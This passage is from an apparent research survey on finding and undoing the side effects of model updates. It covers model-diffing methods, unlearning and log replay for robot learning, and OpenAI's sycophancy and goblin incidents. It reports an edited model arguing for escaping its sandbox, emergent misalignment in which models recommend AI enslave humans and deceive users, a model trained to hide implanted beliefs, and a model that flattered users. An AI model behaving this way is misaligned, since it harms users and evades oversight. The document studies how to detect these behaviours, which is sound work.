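The model that began mentioning goblins would have passed any regression suite that had no question bringing up goblins. An open-ended search compares the old and updated models to find where they differ, without needing a list of questions about particular behaviors. Researchers have looked for differences in the models' written answers, the probabilities behind those answers, the models' internal activity and the changed weights. The further a search moves from the answers toward the weights, the less it depends on asking the right questions, but the harder it is to tell what a difference means for users.

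### One model proposes a difference, another tests it

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare written answers in five steps.

1. They divide a large collection of prompts into groups on similar topics.
2. Both models answer every prompt with the same settings, in up to 112 tokens. The software reserves some prompts in each group, with all their answers, for testing.
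3. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a hypothesis of at most 100 words about how they differ.
4. A cheaper model, the judge, reads the hypothesis and one reserved answer without knowing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the old model. It does this for 80 to 400 answers per hypothesis, half from each model.
5. A hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance, with false-discovery control at 5%. GPT-5 then summarizes the themes that recur among the hypotheses that pass.

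The blind test is necessary because a language model asked to describe a difference will usually describe one, whether or not it exists.

Pope and colleagues measure the separation with the AUC (the AUROC of the previous section). Here it is the chance that an answer from the old model scores higher than one from the updated model. Suppose the judge gives three old answers 90, 70 and 40 points, and three updated answers 60, 50 and 20. The old answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

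To test the procedure on known changes, Pope and colleagues told one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a person with a particular trait, such as being a Buddhist or wanting power, and compared it with a copy that had no such instruction. They used 36 traits with four runs each, and counted only hypotheses from the 35 groups of prompts about other traits. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the hidden trait, and on average 65% of the groups produced such a hypothesis. This was an easy test, because a role-playing instruction affects almost every answer. The average AUC was 0.94. But only 10% of the groups revealed opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to play that role.

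### Ten edits and a drift toward Albania

Pope and colleagues then used ROME to insert ten facts from zsRE into Llama3-8B, one after another. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died, and another gave Tajikistan as the answer to the same question about Mohammad Naseem. The rest concerned dates, parents and universities.

The edits did well on the usual measures, with accuracy on the inserted facts rising from 36% to 98% and locality averaging 80%. A conventional personality test also showed almost no change. The test uses statements from Persona, a collection of 135 categories with 1,000 statements each. When the model is asked whether it agrees with a statement, the test compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next token. The probability of agreement changed by an average of 1.5 percentage points across the categories.

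The free-form answers distinguished the two models much more often. The table shows averages over three runs, with one hypothesis per group of prompts.

| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Hypotheses that passed | Average AUC, same group | Average AUC, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona statements | 135 | 41.0 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| BOLD (openings of Wikipedia sentences) | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
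| TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |

The clearest change was in topic. When asked to complete sentences about actors, the old model listed films and television roles. The edited model often described the same people as exiles, political prisoners or assassination victims connected to Albania or the USSR. The AUC for this hypothesis was 0.877. On prompts about sports and culture, the edited model brought up Belarus, Tajikistan and the KGB. Pope and colleagues suspect that the edits affected more than their targets. This fits ROME's formula, in which part of an inserted change applies to every key that overlaps with the edited one. The edited model also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales and diagnoses, possibly because the edits were written as quiz questions.

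The evidence is much weaker for a third theme, that the edited model more often endorsed dominance and justified harm or deception. Such a change would be alarming because none of the ten facts concerned ethics. For example, when prompted about escaping a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing AI systems, the old model discussed sandboxes as a safety tool, while the edited model more often described them as imprisonment and argued for escape. The AUC was 0.584 on these prompts but 0.492 on other groups of prompts, which is no better than chance.

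Hypotheses also often combine several differences, so a judge may succeed because one part is right even though another is wrong. When Pope and colleagues shortened the sandbox hypothesis to little more than this contrast, the AUC fell to 0.562. If that figure is based on the same 200 judgments as the original, it would not be significant at the 5% level, even without correcting for multiple tests. The drift toward Albania is well established, but the ethical drift still needs a separate test on new answers.

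The experiment also does not show which of the ten edits caused the damage. One bad edit could have caused most of it, and a search after each edit would have identified that edit.

### What a comparison of answers costs and misses

Language-model fees averaged about $0.09 per hypothesis across the three kinds of update that Pope and colleagues examined, and $0.10 for the edits. An audit with 200 hypotheses therefore costs about $20, plus the computing needed to generate tens of thousands of answers. That is trivial for a new release, but auditing 1,000 corrections separately would cost $20,000. The judge accounts for only about a sixth of the fee, so using ten times as many judgments would raise the price per hypothesis to about $0.25 and allow the audit to detect differences about a third as large.

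The results depend heavily on the prompts. Pope and colleagues also compared Llama2-7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On the Persona statements, none of the 135 hypotheses passed, which is reassuring about false alarms, but an auditor who had only those prompts would have concluded that nothing had changed. On BOLD, ten of 50 hypotheses passed. The retrained model more often left blanks, gave people the wrong professions or replaced facts with vague remarks, on subjects unrelated to Harry Potter.

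The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the judge. For the ten edits, an average of 29 hypotheses per collection passed with the standard judge, compared with 14 and 17 with two alternative judges. All three judges agreed on which kind of update had changed the model most, so that finding is more reliable than the count.

The search is likely to miss rare failures. If an update makes one answer in 100 dangerous, there is an 82% chance that GPT-5 sees no dangerous answers among the 20 it reads from the updated model. It would then propose no hypothesis about the danger, and collecting more judgments would not reveal it.

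### Next-token scores on unrelated text

A behavior can become more likely without appearing in any sampled answer. If an update raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000, nobody will notice it in a few thousand answers. The KL divergence is also barely affected, because it weights each token by its old probability. But the token's logit, the raw score behind the probability, rises by about 2.3 relative to the other tokens, which is a large change.

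Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, search for such changes using text unrelated to the update. They feed the old and new models the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages. At each of these 30,000 positions, they record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the old model to the new one. They then list the 100 tokens recorded most often. After training on documents about baking cakes, for example, a model may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. The method needs no access to a model's internal activity, but both models must divide text into the same tokens.

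A variant groups tokens that tend to rise in the same places. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters. These came from the headings of the training documents, which nobody had set out to teach the model.

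The hardest test used a model with 52 implanted false beliefs about reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The model had also been trained to conceal these beliefs. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them, so it may have missed up to two thirds. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth among the tokens, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. Using other texts revealed some of the missing beliefs. For example, Spanish or multilingual text produced color words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers.

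This hit rate is probably higher than an auditor would get, because Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor who sees "iron", "calcium" and "copper" learns that something about chemical elements has changed, but would have to question the model further to discover that it now believes graders prefer answers that quote atomic numbers. Tokens such as "math" and "Tech" are even vaguer. The result also does not include a false-alarm rate.

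The list also contains only tokens that became more likely. A lost skill or a weakened refusal might show up mainly in tokens that became less likely. An auditor could find those by reversing the subtraction, but Kocher and colleagues tested only whether the method reveals what training added. Still, running 30,000 tokens through two models takes so little compute that an auditor could do it after every update. The corrected topic would probably dominate the list, so the tokens worth investigating are those with no apparent connection to it.

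### Comparing internal features

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models' activations instead of their outputs. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many unrelated concepts, so MNEME translates them into a sparse dictionary of roughly 100,000 features, of which only about 100 are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept, such as statistical significance or religious language.

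Both models share this dictionary. For each piece of text, one encoder takes the activations of both models at the same layer and selects the active features. Two decoders, one for each model, use these features to reconstruct the activations. The update has amplified the features that contribute more to the updated model's activations than to the old model's, and suppressed those that contribute less. Another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly, describes what they have in common and reduces the description to a category of one or two words.

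Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME on three models from which they had removed dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They checked whether its categories matched the school and university subjects on which the models' scores had fallen. Accuracy was between 92% and 98%, compared with 47% for random guessing.

MNEME was also tested on a model trained to write insecure code. It identified 63% of the subjects in which this model had become worse, and 91.5% of the subjects it flagged really had declined. It also identified 68% of the model's new harmful behaviors. It raised no false alarms in that second test, but its accuracy was also 68%, which suggests that the test contained no harmless behaviors to flag by mistake.

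After ordinary instruction training, which can weaken a model's safety, MNEME's accuracy was 92.9%. GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing from the kind of training alone, without examining either model. (The paper's introduction gives different figures for some of these tests, including 50% instead of 68% for the harmful behaviors.)

MNEME is a poor fit for frequent small updates. Each new pair of models needs a new dictionary, trained on about 200 million tokens of text that both models process. The dictionaries accounted for a little over 95% of the variation in the activations. One correction may change the activations by less than the remaining 5%, in which case the dictionary could miss it entirely.

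### Describing a weight change in words

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, examine the update itself instead of using test prompts. They trained a copy of the language model Qwen3-14B, which they call the Reader, to describe weight changes. To produce examples, they taught the model one new fact or tendency at a time, starting from the original model each time. They used 64 training steps on questions and answers that all expressed that fact or tendency, and stored the result as an adapter. They then attached the adapter to the Reader, asked it a general question about what it had just learned, and trained it to give the right description. In a quarter of the cases the adapter was empty or random, and the right answer was that there was nothing to report.

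On adapters it had not seen before, the Reader produced at least one correct description in 100 attempts for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviors. Even in those cases, an auditor would have to work out which of the 100 descriptions were correct.

The Reader may be more useful for checking a suspicion. Each token of the correct description was on average about 13% more probable with the matching adapter attached than with another adapter of the same kind. At that rate, a 20-token description would be about 12 times as probable. An operator could describe a feared side effect, such as "refuses fewer harmful requests", and see whether attaching the update makes that description more probable. But Chen and colleagues have shown only that this works on average for the change an update was meant to make, which the person who gave the correction already knows.

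Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, trained models to report the side effects of their own fine-tuning. They collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, many built for purposes unrelated to safety. Using 1,523 prompts in 13 safety categories, they measured how much more or less each model complied with harmful requests than the model it was fine-tuned from. They then trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe these changes when asked.

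The add-on computes its answer from two separate inputs, the output of the original weights and the contribution of the fine-tuning. Yoshida and colleagues report that it also works on models and safety categories absent from its training, and that it generally does better than earlier add-ons without this separation. An operator still has to name a safety category in the question, so the method would not reveal a drift toward Albania.

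### Predicting side effects from the training data

All the methods described so far require an updated model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict side effects from the old model and the training data, so that an operator could reject the data before using it. They run the training examples through the old model, record its internal state in every layer at the last token of each example, and average these states over the examples. They then add a multiple of this average to the old model's internal state while it answers test questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and count how often it gives a particular answer.

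The test used data that looks harmless but changes a model's preferences. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite.

| Favorite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

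The method predicted the right direction in three of the four cases, though it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. In the fourth case, New York City, it predicted a rise when the preference almost disappeared. The predictions are also more accurate than an operator could expect, because Wang and colleagues tried different multiples of the average and reported the best result. An operator who does not yet know the outcome cannot choose the multiple that way. The choice matters because multiples of 3 or more made the model produce nonsense.

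The prediction took 18% to 27% as much computing time as actual training on Qwen3-14B. This saving matters less for one correction than for a large dataset, because an operator can quickly apply one correction to a copy of the model. A prediction using only four examples did show the preference for Reagan rising from 9.4% to 15.6%, but the actual training used 8,747 examples, all of the same kind. Wang and colleagues leave predictions about individual examples to future work.

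### Why values and refusals belong in the search

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also became malicious in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The models recommended that AI enslave humans, gave harmful advice and deceived users. An auditor listing behaviors related to insecure code would have included other programming tasks and perhaps questions about computer security, but would probably not have thought to include questions about how AI should treat humans.

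A test of refusals alone might not have revealed the problem. Kassem and colleagues point out that the insecure-code model differs from a jailbroken one, which has been tricked into ignoring its safety training, and that standard jailbreak tests do not capture its behavior. In a related experiment by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.8% of attack prompts before training, 45.4% after training on insecure code, and 47.9% after training on secure code, so by this measure the harmless data did more damage. An audit therefore needs open questions about what the model values and would do with power, as well as requests it should refuse.

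A general comparison of answers could easily miss emergent misalignment. When Kassem and colleagues reproduced it in a model with seven billion weights, about 4.7% of the answers were harmful. If these answers were the only difference between the old and updated models, and a judge recognized every one but scored all other answers at random, the AUC would be only 0.5 + 0.047/2 ≈ 0.52. Pope and colleagues used 200 judgments per hypothesis for the edits, but by their planning formula, a hypothesis with this AUC would need about 11,000 to have an 80% chance of passing when 135 hypotheses are tested.

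Counting harmful answers directly is far more sensitive. With 200 answers from each model, an auditor would expect about nine harmful answers from the updated model. If the old model gave none, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.004. So fixed questions about values and refusals are worth including, even in a search for unexpected changes.

The original experiment used thousands of training examples, far more than one correction. In the studies compared here, the smallest training set with a broad effect on safety had ten. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote those examples to encourage complete obedience, but included nothing openly harmful. After training on them, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with a wide range of harmful requests. MNEME identified 82% of the resulting harmful behaviors.

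Ten examples are fewer than the 16 samples that OpenClaw-RL collects before each training step, so even a small batch of corrections could be enough to cause such a shift. But Qi and colleagues designed their examples to cause it, and ordinary corrections would rarely all change the model in the same way. Whether one correction can do the same is unknown. It may be most plausible when a user objects to a refusal, or tells a coding assistant to leave out a security check, and the system then trains on that single complaint many times.

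### No test yet on a single correction

None of these methods has been tested for finding the side effects of a single human correction. Pope and colleagues came close, but they examined the model only after the last of their ten edits. Chen and colleagues used updates that each introduced a single fact or tendency, but they built each update from a set of examples and asked the Reader only about the intended change. The smallest update in the MNEME tests came from ten examples. The tests of Diff Mining and of prediction from data involved training on whole collections of documents or conversations, and Yoshida and colleagues used models that other people had adapted for entire tasks.

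The search could perform much worse on a single correction. If each of the ten ROME edits had contributed equally to the changes on BOLD, a single edit would produce an average AUC of about 0.52 instead of 0.71, and each hypothesis would need more than 10,000 judgments. But the references to Albania probably came mostly from the edit about Tirana, so a search after that edit alone might have detected them as easily as the search after all ten.

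Researchers could settle much of this with the thousands of pairs of models from existing experiments on single edits. Some of these pairs have known side effects, such as the change to Vladimir Bukovsky's native language. Researchers could run each search on the pairs, without giving it the known side effects, and count how many it finds. They could also run it on two identical copies of the old model to measure how often it reports a difference that does not exist.

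In a system that pools corrections, even a search that passed this test could show that the updated model now steers conversations toward Albania, but not which correction caused it.

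## Rerunning the learning history without the correction

To find out whether a correction caused a change in behavior, an operator can retrain the model without that correction and see whether the change disappears. If the correction was one of 16 pooled in the latest update, this takes one update from the saved old weights. If it was the only correction in that update, no retraining is needed, because the old model was trained without it.

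An older correction is harder to isolate because every later update started from weights it had changed, and people gave later corrections to a model that had already learned from it. Tests run just before and after its own update miss these delayed effects. Pathak and Krishna measured them by rerunning a simulated robot's entire history with one person left out.

### The simulated users and the log

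Their first task is the delivery through a low or high gap in a wall. In the second, an arm with three joints lifts an object over a block and onto a shelf. The users are programs with fixed preferences. In the delivery task, user A's preferences are the low gap and a low drop position, B's are the high gap and a high drop position, and C's are the high gap, a middle drop position and a slow speed. In the arm task, the users' preferences differ in elbow direction, shelf position and joint speed.

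The robot first learns from 200 demonstrations. In each of four sessions, a user then watches the robot make ten attempts, or episodes, and corrects it when it does something they dislike. After each session, the system takes 200 gradient steps, training on the new corrections, the demonstrations, and the buffer, which stores the corrections from all earlier sessions.

After each session, the system adds a record to a log:

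- who gave the corrections, and when
- the corrections, each with the action the robot itself would have taken
- the random seed and the number of gradient steps
- a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights from before the update

Repeating the logged updates in order reproduces the deployed policy exactly.

Such logs also work for language models. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and recorded the examples, seed and learning rate of every small batch. For the largest model, this record was 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint. Replaying the training without a random 5% of the examples gave exactly the same weights as a separate reference run. The replay had to leave the removed examples' places in the sequence blank, because closing the gaps produced different weights. An exact match is guaranteed only with the same software and the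 same kind of processor. The two runs also shared most of their code, so comparing them could not reveal an error common to both.

### The counterfactual policy and the noise floor

The counterfactual policy is the one the robot would have if the removed user had never taken part. Pathak and Krishna compute it by rerunning the whole deployment without that user. The remaining users respond to what the robot does in the rerun, so their corrections can change too. Log replay instead repeats their recorded corrections in the original order, even where they would have corrected the robot differently in a rerun.

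To compare two policies, Pathak and Krishna give both the same 1,000 states and average the distance between the actions they choose. This distance would not be zero even after a perfect removal, because training is random. They therefore rerun the counterfactual with three new training seeds and use the average distance from the original counterfactual as the noise floor. If two counterfactual robots that differ only in their seeds are 3 units apart, then a distance of 3 units between a replayed robot and the counterfactual is no evidence that the removal failed.

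The noise floor can be high. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. They would need about 40 runs of each version to detect a difference of 3.2 points. However, the language the model reasoned in hardly varied between seeds. One correction involves far less training than their 59,000 examples, so its noise floor should be lower. An auditor still has to measure it separately for each behavior.

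A single floor for a whole task can also mislead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, found that the floor for a cup-moving robot varied fourfold between phases of the task. A pooled floor would have wrongly made their best edit look as close to retraining as noise allows.

The floor is still needed with exact replay. Exact replay guarantees that the omitted correction caused the difference between the two models, but leaving out a correction can also disturb training in the same arbitrary way that changing the seed does. A difference below the floor may be real for that pair of models and still not recur in another run.

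### Takeovers and the order of training

Log replay worked when users took control and finished the episode themselves, as in HG-DAgger. The replayed policy's distance from the counterfactual policy was 0.91 times the noise floor in the delivery task and 0.90 times with the arm. This distance can be below the noise floor because replay uses the same seeds as the counterfactual run, while the floor is measured with new seeds.

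The more obvious method is to delete the user's data and train once on everything else, mixed together. In the delivery task, the resulting distance from the counterfactual was 1.30 times the floor. Pathak and Krishna tested whether this error arose because the other users' corrections still carried the removed user's influence. In their control, everyone corrected the original, unchanged robot, so no correction could depend on an earlier one. The distance after one-pass retraining was still 1.30 times the floor. With the arm, the control reduced the error by 26%, so dependence between users explained only a minor part of it.

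One-pass retraining fails mainly because it loses the order of training. The deployed robot trained on the latest sessions last, which a mixed batch does not reproduce. Replaying the same sessions in shuffled order moved the result 0.44 noise floors farther away. The error also consistently favored whichever user came first in each round. Reversing the order from ABC to CBA changed the favored user from A to C. An operator who retrains without the log can therefore introduce a new bias while removing an old one.

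### Why nudges are harder to remove

Some robots keep running their own policy while a person pushes them toward a better action, as in the book and belt tasks of Xu and colleagues. Pathak and Krishna model such a nudge as

a = (1 − α) × a_robot + α × a_user

where α is the strength of the correction. At α = 1 the user has full control. At α = 0.3, the recorded action is 70% the robot's own.

Suppose an earlier user has taught the robot to move up at a speed of 10, and without that user it would have moved at 0. A later user wants a speed of 20. If the later user takes over, the log records 20 in either case. If they nudge the robot with strength 0.3, the log records 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13, but it would have recorded 6 without the earlier user. Deleting the earlier user's corrections leaves the 13 in the log instead of changing it to 6.

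The table shows the results for both kinds of correction. The last two columns give the distance from the counterfactual in thousandths of each task's action units, so only rows for the same task are comparable.

| Task and kind of correction | Log replay (multiples of the noise floor) | One-pass retraining | One-pass retraining when users correct an unchanged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, takeover | 0.91 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
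| Delivery, nudge (α = 0.3) | 1.50 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Arm, takeover | 0.90 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Arm, nudge (α = 0.3) | 1.69 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

In the delivery task, replay differed from the counterfactual by more than noise could explain at strengths from 0.2 to 0.6. At strengths from 0.2 to 0.45, the replayed robot also followed the removed user's preferences in 2 to 6 more episodes per 100 than it should have. No other method matched the counterfactual either.

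Because the log contains the robot's own action, an operator can try to rebuild each correction by adding the recorded push to the replayed robot's action. In the example, the push was 13 − 10 = 3, so the rebuilt correction is 0 + 3 = 3. That is closer to the right value, 6, than the original 13, yet rebuilt corrections did worse than the original ones at every strength tested. Pathak and Krishna attribute this to the error that remains in the labels, but for weak nudges that error should be smaller than the one it replaces. Perhaps rebuilding also feeds the replayed policy's random errors back into its training.

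The researchers tested perfect labels by rebuilding the corrections from each user's true preferences, which a real operator would not know. This reduced the excess of old habits by 43% to 64% for strengths up to 0.3. The distance from the counterfactual hardly changed, because the removed user had also affected which situations the others corrected, and no log contains corrections for situations that never arose.

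### When replay gives the wrong sign

The same problem can reverse an auditor's conclusion. For example, a clumsy correction might make a robot brush against a shelf, and the next user might respond by teaching it to keep its distance. Replaying the history without the correction keeps the lesson about distance, so the correction seems to have done only harm. In a true rerun, the robot never touches the shelf, nobody teaches it to keep its distance, and it may end up worse than the robot that received the correction.

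*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur even when a learner makes only two choices between two options. In general, even replay results for every possible continuation would not determine the result of a rerun. But if the learner affects later data only through its actions, and chooses those actions partly at random, an analyst can estimate the result by giving more weight to the recorded histories that the altered learner would have been more likely to produce. This does not work for a robot that always takes the same action in the same state, because its log contains no examples of the alternatives.

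Rege also shows that the gap between replay and rerun shrinks with the square of the learning rate if the learning rate is small and the learner keeps trying both options. Pathak and Krishna's takeovers are consistent with a small gap, because the removed user's presence slightly changed where and why the other users intervened, but not how much they corrected.

### Tracing a behavior to a contributor

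An operator who notices a strange habit has to trace it to the user who taught it. Pathak and Krishna tested whether an operator can do this from the log, using six users with random preferences. They defined each user's true influence on a behavior, such as the share of trips through the low gap, as how much the behavior changed when they reran the deployment without that user. They then ranked the users from the log alone and compared this ranking with the true one using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

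Removing each user by replay gave a correlation of 0.25 for takeovers and 0.32 for nudges. Counting each user's corrections in the direction of the behavior gave 0.24 and 0.25, which was not significantly worse, and needed no training, while replay took about 18,000 gradient steps. Replay was better at identifying the most influential user. It did so in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 17% for counting, which was no better than chance. When one of three users was clearly harmful because they wanted objects placed outside the goal, replay identified that user in 85% to 95% of runs.

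The low correlations may partly reflect noise in the reference, since each true influence came from a single rerun. Attribution is no easier for single pieces of data. *f-INE* (2025) found that the scores of three common attribution methods change when only the order of the training data changes. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the influence of individual steps in the training of simulated walking robots, but their estimates had correlations of only 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of retraining. Including the effect on later data made almost no difference, though the test covered just two rounds of training. In another simulation, they found steps that looked harmful at first but proved helpful over more rounds, so an early estimate can make the wrong correction look harmful.

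### Rolling back an update

The operator can easily undo the latest update by reloading the checkpoint saved before it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that without a saved copy there is no practical way to recover the exact old model. The operator should also restore the optimizer's running averages, which affect the size of later steps, and delete the rejected correction from the buffer.

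Later training on the buffer can teach the correction again, which is why 15% of a removed user's habit survived in the experiment described in the first section. Most of the fading happened in the first two rounds of sessions. When the remaining users disagreed about which gap to use, the habit faded completely, even though the old corrections were still in the buffer.

An operator cannot undo an old update by subtracting it. In the one-weight network from the first section, a correction lowered w from 3 to 2.6. Suppose a second user then asks for an output of 3 at x = 1. With the same step size, w rises to 2.64. Subtracting the first update gives 3.04. Without the first correction, the output at x = 1 would already have been 3, so w would have stayed at 3.

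Reloading a checkpoint from before the old correction discards everything the model has learned since. Replaying the training log from that checkpoint restores the other corrections but repeats all the later training. Abdullah X calculates that removing one example from a random point means repeating about half the history on average, and removing 20 scattered examples means repeating 95%.

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA, reduces the retraining needed by dividing the data among separate models that vote on each answer. Removing an example requires retraining only one model, from a checkpoint saved before it was trained on that example. With 20 models, removing eight examples from a simple classification task was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. On the harder ImageNet task, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times as fast, and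 top-five accuracy fell by 19 points, though starting from a pretrained model reduced such losses. SISA also suits corrections poorly, because correcting one of 20 models may not change the answer.

Removable adapters avoid retraining only if they do not depend on one another. Pathak and Krishna trained each user's adapter while the others were active. Deleting one reduced the arm's success from 76% to 2%, because the adapters had learned to work together. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains adapters on successive portions of the data, and removing an early portion means switching off every later adapter. The method limits how much is lost by training copies on the portions in different orders, which is impossible when corrections arrive one at a time.

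In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) train a separate adapter for each edit, freeze it and activate it only for inputs that closely match the edit. When they disabled four edits, the original wrong answers returned, and a fifth edit they had kept still worked. The design makes this result likely, but five questions are a very small test. Disabling an edit also cannot undo what people later taught the model in response to it.

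Without a log or a checkpoint, an operator can only try to suppress the correction's effects. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that weakens the parts of an edited matrix that seem to carry an unwanted fact. On GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, only 74% of the answers about other edited facts stayed the same, so an operator would need to audit the reversal too.

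Another approach, gradient ascent, trains the model to fit the unwanted data worse. It lowered the arm's success from 76% to 54%. Its effects also depend on the order in which the model learned its data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, taught language models the same four datasets in different orders, then used gradient ascent and two related methods to remove one dataset. The resulting change in mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 points between orders, and removal was usually slowest when the models had learned the unwanted data last. The most recent correction may therefore be the hardest to undo with gradient ascent, although it is the easiest to undo with a checkpoint.

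A model can perform well after a rollback even if the correction still influences it. Li and colleagues edited a real robot arm that had learned a bad release point from 30 of its 130 demonstrations. The edited arm succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, but the edit had closed only 25% of the gap between its actions and the noise floor around a retrained policy. An outside auditor cannot rely on stored weights either. According to *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), neither the final weights nor a series of checkpoints can prove that a company removed training data, because a dishonest company could obtain the same weights in another way.

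### From a whole user to one correction

Pathak and Krishna removed whole users, each of whom had watched 40 episodes, but the deployed policy was still only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the counterfactual. The effect of a single takeover would usually be too small to distinguish from the noise. Averaging over many runs can reveal smaller effects, but measuring an effect one fortieth as large with the same relative precision takes 1,600 times as many runs.

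Isolating a correction's effect immediately after its update takes far less compute than rerunning the learning history. An auditor can repeat that one update with many seeds, with and without the correction, and compare the two groups. This measures the immediate effect well, but it cannot capture any influence the correction has on the corrections people give later.

The simulated robots are also much simpler than deployed ones, with small networks that take a few positions as input instead of camera images. Learning from corrections made the arm worse at its task even without the harmful user, lowering its success rate from 92% to 60%. The scripted users are perfectly consistent and use only one kind of correction, whereas people change their minds and mix takeovers with nudges. With real users, the operator cannot repeat the deployment without one person, so cannot check whether replay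 has produced the right robot.

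## What deployed systems and their regulation show

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of the update and the tests it had passed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

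This update was far larger than a single correction. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

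An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without the ratings, which would have isolated the ratings' effect.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new model with those of users given the old one. Users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI trusted the favorable results over the testers' impressions.

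The A/B test was not independent evidence, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. If users rate flattering answers highly, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on those measures.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

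Testing changes separately does not show that their combination is safe. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 1.2 points to the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 1.8 points after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.6 after all three. The same could happen with a batch of corrections that each passed an audit.

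OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and let behavioral problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. The new tests check only for sycophancy, so detecting other, unexpected faults depends mostly on the testers and volunteers.

### A habit that spread beyond one personality

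ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins is a clearer example of a side effect, because OpenAI knew which answers the training was supposed to change. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward designed for the optional "Nerdy" personality favored answers that mentioned these creatures. The reward applied only when the prompt requested that personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy prompt.

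Users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, rather than a failing test, prompted the investigation. A safety researcher who had noticed the model mentioning creatures asked colleagues to check for that too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, but the increase did not seem alarming at the time. The investigators traced the cause only months later, after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. Nerdy answers then made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per answer about 78 times that of other responses.

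By then, GPT-5.5 was already training on data that contained many examples with the two words. When a company trains new models on answers from old ones, a side effect can persist after the model where it began is retired.

### Models that change several times a day

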